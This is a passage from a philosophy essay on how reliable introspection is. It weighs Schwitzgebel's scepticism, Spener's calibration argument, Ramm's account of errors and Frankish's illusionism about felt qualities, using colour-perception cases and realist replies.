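Schwitzgebel argues that people's experiences are unlikely to differ as much as their descriptions of them. Human feet vary in shape, but they all have skin on the outside and bones within, and he expects experience to vary within similar limits. Two people with nearly identical eyes and behaviour probably don't differ so much that one sees a hundred degrees clearly at a glance and the other only two. The dress is compatible with this, since it involves a difference in colour and not in the basic structure of vision. But it shows that people can disagree sharply about what they are seeing without anyone being wrong about their own experience.

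Agreement between reports, however, does not limit how wrong they could be, because everyone might make the same mistake. Still, the lack of an outside standard does not necessarily prevent us from judging their accuracy. The makers of early thermometers had no better thermometer to check them against, so they relied on fixed points, such as melting ice, and on agreement between instruments that worked in different ways.

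Some experiments check introspection in a similar way. Ramm cites a 2011 study by Joel Pearson, Rosanne Rademaker and Frank Tong on how vivid people's mental images are. People imagined a coloured pattern, rated how vivid the image was, and then looked at two different patterns, one shown to each eye. People tend to see only one of the two patterns at a time, and imagining a pattern beforehand makes it more likely to be the one they see. This effect was larger when people had rated the image as more vivid. The ratings therefore tracked something real about the images, but concluding that this was how vivid the images felt requires a further assumption.

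### Tasks that depend on how things look

Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, looks to everyday success for a standard by which to calibrate introspection. A birdwatcher who sees a blur through binoculars turns the wheel until things look sharp. Spener thinks a natural explanation is that the birdwatcher knows by introspection how things look. Similarly, a diner who orders the right size of pizza may do so partly by judging correctly how hungry they feel.

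Mistaken judgements about our own experience have practical consequences, which is an answer to the complaint that nobody corrects us. The birdwatcher who stops too early fails to identify the bird, and the diner who misjudges their hunger leaves half the pizza or goes home wanting more. Spener compares introspection to a voice in someone's head that announces each morning whether the bus will be late. If the voice had been right for months, it would be reasonable to trust it.

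Colour provides similar tasks. Suppose someone mixes paint until it looks the same as the paint on a wall, then uses it to cover a stain there. If visitors never notice the repair, the judgement that the two paints looked the same was probably right, at least for people with similar eyesight.

However, people might do these things without introspection. The birdwatcher may think only about whether the bird is blurred, and the decorator only about whether the paints match. Spener accepts that people can do such tasks in several ways, and that a regular customer may order the usual pizza out of habit. Her argument requires only that introspection is sometimes part of the best explanation. According to Bayne, Schwitzgebel has replied that it is an open question how many everyday abilities rely on introspection.

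Success also supports judgements only at the level of detail that the task requires. Ordering well shows that people know roughly how hungry they are, but not that they know exactly. Focusing binoculars shows that people can tell sharp from blurred, but not that they can tell how much of their visual field is sharp. An invisible repair would not show whether people have a hundred different responses to single colours, as Papineau suggests, or a million. And the birdwatcher would succeed as long as the judgement "that looks blurred" varied in the right way with some state of the visual system, whether or not that state had a felt quality. An illusionist can therefore accept everything Spener says about binoculars.

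### Ordinary mistakes about an unusual subject

Ramm leaves open whether judgements about experience are wrong more often than judgements about the world, but rejects the claim that they are wrong because people form them by a process with faults of its own. Ramm argues that most errors about experience come from limits of attention, memory and concepts that also affect judgements about the world.

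Suppose coloured lights flash in quick succession (green, red, yellow, blue, green, yellow, red) and a viewer fails to report the blue. They may never have stored it, or may have lost it when the next light came on. Either way, they are as wrong about which lights flashed as about which colours they experienced. People can hold only about four items in mind at once, so they also have trouble counting a hen's speckles, whether they glimpse the hen or imagine it.

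Ramm's account helps to explain why colour experiences are easy to judge. We can teach someone the concept of turquoise by showing them a turquoise opal, which gives them a sample of the experience to attach the concept to. Nobody can produce a feeling of tenderness on demand in the same way. Colours in the centre of vision also stay steady while people look at them, unlike most feelings and mental images. We should therefore expect people to judge an experience well when it is simple and steady, they attend to it, and they have a suitable concept for it.

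Introspection could use the same process as perception and still be less accurate, as a camera takes worse pictures of moving things than of still ones. At least one source of error also seems peculiar to experience, which can change when people examine it. If they look at something at the edge of their visual field to check how clearly they see it, it becomes clear, whereas looking at a distant hill doesn't change the hill.

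Another reply to Schwitzgebel is that his evidence shows only faults of prediction, memory and language. People wrongly predict what they will see out of the corner of an eye, forget what their dreams were like, and disagree about how to use the word "thought". This reply also explains many of the colour cases, including the patient who sorted colours perfectly but misnamed them. But it doesn't explain every error about how things in front of us look. Schwitzgebel mentions showing a cross with lines of equal length to people who know that a vertical line sometimes looks longer than a horizontal one. They don't have to remember or name anything, yet they may hesitate over whether the vertical line looks longer to them, change their minds, or report an illusion they don't have because a theory leads them to expect it.

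The same could happen with two identical greys on slightly different backgrounds. A viewer might be unsure whether one looks lighter, and any answer they gave could be false. The mistake would lie in comparing how the two greys look, so the reply about prediction, memory and language has to include comparison too. It then covers most of the evidence from colour, though probably not the emotions that Schwitzgebel fails to find in himself.

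### From unreliability to illusionism

Schwitzgebel thinks that people have experiences but describe them badly. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) defends the more radical view that experience only seems to have felt qualities. Frankish begins by asking what we should do if someone seemed to move objects by thought alone. We could accept the power as real and revise physics, explain it by known forces, or look for the trick. Illusionists take the third approach to felt qualities.

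Illusionists don't deny that people see colours, feel pain or care about either. Frankish claims that when someone attends to an experience of red, introspection responds to a physical state of the brain and misrepresents it as having a simple felt quality. He calls the physical property that triggers the mistake "quasi-phenomenal". He contrasts this with a weaker view, on which experiences have felt qualities, but ones that lack some of the features philosophers have claimed for them, such as being private or impossible to describe.

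Some illusionists describe consciousness as an optical illusion in the brain's perception of itself. The comparison is meant to show that the mistake arises in how the brain represents its own states, before people form theories about them, so seeing the arguments against it wouldn't be enough to remove it.

Frankish doesn't infer illusionism directly from the fact that people make introspective errors. He says that if people regularly overestimate how detailed and stable their visual experience is, it is at least possible to be under an illusion about one's own experience. The errors are one part of a longer argument, which one can set out as follows:

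1. People sometimes misjudge their own experience.
2. So introspection could be wrong in representing experiences as having felt qualities.
3. Felt qualities resist physical explanation, and nobody can detect them except by introspection.
4. An illusion of felt qualities would be easier to explain than the qualities themselves.
5. So felt qualities are probably an illusion.

Colour errors give the first step only modest support, because most of them are errors of comparing, remembering or naming. The second step needs a separate argument. A thermometer that is often a few degrees out gives us no reason to think that temperature doesn't exist. The third and fourth steps belong to the general debate about mind and matter, and colour errors have almost no bearing on them. Papineau, for example, would reject the third because he thinks felt qualities are physical states of the brain.

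Frankish supports the second step by arguing that a felt quality could affect what people think, say and remember only if the mind represented it, and any representation can be false. Chalmers would answer that the quality is itself part of the thought about it, so the thought can't occur without the quality. Frankish objects that including a quality in a thought doesn't make the thought about that quality, just as including iron filings wouldn't make it about iron. Some process would have to detect the quality and pass the information to the rest of the mind, and that process could go wrong.

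This is a reasonable demand on Chalmers, who relies on attention to connect the thought with the quality. But it shows only that defenders of the guarantee need to explain how attention makes this connection, not that the connection fails.

### How far the checker shadow is a good comparison

Like the checker-shadow illusion, the illusion that Frankish describes would persist in people who know about it. A viewer who has sampled both squares with the eyedropper tool still sees A as darker than B, and a convinced illusionist still finds it natural to say that oranges look a certain way. People believe that A is a darker grey because of how vision handles contrast and shadows, and they would believe it across a range of pixel values. Illusionists hope to explain belief in felt qualities in a similar way, without assuming that such qualities exist.

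The comparison fails when we try to correct the illusion. Anyone can check the two squares by measuring them or laying a card over their surroundings. Frankish reports the philosopher Derk Pereboom's point that we can't check introspection with an instrument or by looking from somewhere else. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares consciousness to an object made by Richard Gregory that looks like a solid but impossible triangle from exactly one position and like an ungainly open shape from anywhere else. Unlike visitors who walk round Gregory's object, we can't move to another position to check our own experience.

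Frankish answers that we can inspect the brain from outside, and that we find no felt qualities when we do. But the eyedropper measures what viewers had misjudged, whereas a brain scanner measures something like blood flow. The absence of orange from a scan would reveal a mistake only if an experience of orange had to show up there as orange. Someone who identifies the experience with a brain process will say that the scan does detect it, although we describe it in other terms.

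The two cases also differ because viewers of Adelson's picture have seen many real differences between greys and know what they are like. If illusionism is true, nobody has ever had a genuine felt quality to compare with the false ones.

### Why illusionism is hard to believe

People are surprised to learn that A and B match, but they soon accept it. By contrast, many people find illusionism absurd. Kammerer argues in *Can you believe it?* that illusionists have to explain why, a task he calls the illusion meta-problem.

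One answer is that introspection very strongly inclines people to believe in felt qualities. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano compares this with the belief that white light is pure. People held it because white looks simple, and it made Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture hard to accept. Kammerer thinks strength of belief is not enough. He is as sure as he could be that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine being wrong, for instance because he is dreaming. When he looks at a friend's red dress, he can't clearly imagine that it merely seems to him that he is having an experience of red. As soon as he thinks of the supposed illusion, it seems to be the experience itself.

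Kammerer thinks that illusionists could solve the problem, and he is not arguing that illusionism is false. If they solved it, they could say that their theory predicts its own implausibility. As he recognises, this would help them only if they also had independent reasons for the theory. Someone could claim that the sky is really green and that our brains prevent us from believing it, which would also predict our disbelief.

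Pereboom has tried to make illusionism seem less strange by giving examples of ordinary introspective mistakes, but Kammerer doubts that they help. The colour cases suggest why. People who learn that they misremembered a green, or that their peripheral vision is less colourful than they thought, can say what they got wrong and what the truth is. Someone told that no experience has ever had a felt quality may not know what they are supposed to accept.

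### Realist replies

The philosopher John Searle argues that an illusion of consciousness would itself be conscious. Frankish quotes him as saying that "the existence of the appearance is the reality". A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but on his view, if it seems to someone that they are experiencing green, they are.

Frankish answers that "seems" can mean two things. If it means that the person has an experience that feels like an experience of green, Searle is right, but only trivially. It can also mean that the person represents themselves as having such an experience, perhaps just by being disposed to judge that they do, and this representation can be false. This is enough to show that illusionism doesn't contradict itself.

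It is less clear that a look could be just a disposition to judge. Suppose a hypnotist gives someone a strong urge to call a white wall green. The person might even believe the wall is green, although it still looks white to them. Illusionists have to say what is missing from this case. Frankish thinks the illusion depends on much more than a belief, and involves a complex set of sensory states that trigger many thoughts, motives and feelings. Someone to whom a wall really looks green can pick it out at a glance from white ones, may find it restful, and will put it with grass when sorting by colour. A realist will reply that a person could do all this without the wall looking any way to them. Frankish thinks we could not clearly imagine this if we knew everything about these sensory states. Nobody knows nearly enough about them to test the prediction.

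Another reply, like the one a commenter made to Jack, is that people can't misclassify a quality unless it exists. If so, errors of this sort presuppose the qualities whose existence illusionists deny.

The reply shows that such errors are not evidence for illusionism by themselves, since we identify them by assuming that we know how the colour really looks to the person. But it doesn't refute illusionism. Frankish imagines a gullible visitor at a séance who refers to "that kind of ectoplasm". The words pick out something in the room, perhaps a piece of cloth, but not ectoplasm. Likewise, someone who misclassifies an experience may have put a real brain state in the wrong group.

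A more modest reply is that errors about a thing's details don't show that the thing doesn't exist. Early astronomers were right that there were stars, though badly wrong about their distance. But sometimes the thing doesn't exist. Around 1900 some astronomers mapped nonexistent canals on Mars and disagreed about where they ran.

Frankish thinks that felt qualities are more like the canals. Many philosophers accept that these qualities are not private, indescribable or independent of everything else in the mind, and he asks what is left of them without those features. A realist can answer that what is left is the way orange looks. Colour errors don't help Frankish much here. They suggest that experience is less detailed, exact and stable than people suppose, but a quality could lack all three features without being private or indescribable.

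### How much the colour errors add

According to Frankish, the other reasons for illusionism are so strong that if there is even a remote possibility that we are wrong about felt qualities, we should conclude that we probably are. Whether this follows depends on how remote the possibility is. Suppose someone gives illusionism one chance in a thousand, and thinks the failure to explain felt qualities is a hundred times more likely if they are an illusion than if they are real. They should then raise the chance to about 9 per cent. Someone who makes the same comparison but starts at one in twenty should end up at about 84 per cent.

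Colour errors could affect the starting figure only to the extent that they are more likely if people can be wrong about having felt qualities at all. People would probably misremember greens and miss small differences between greys whether or not they could be wrong about that. The most relevant errors are those in which people believe that a colour is present in their experience when it may not be, because these come closest to the mistake illusionists describe. Some people in Cohen's virtual-reality experiment may have made this error when the edges of the scene turned grey. But people discover such errors by attending to the edge of their vision and noticing that it lacks the colour they see in the centre, and an illusionist has to hold that the centre lacks it too.
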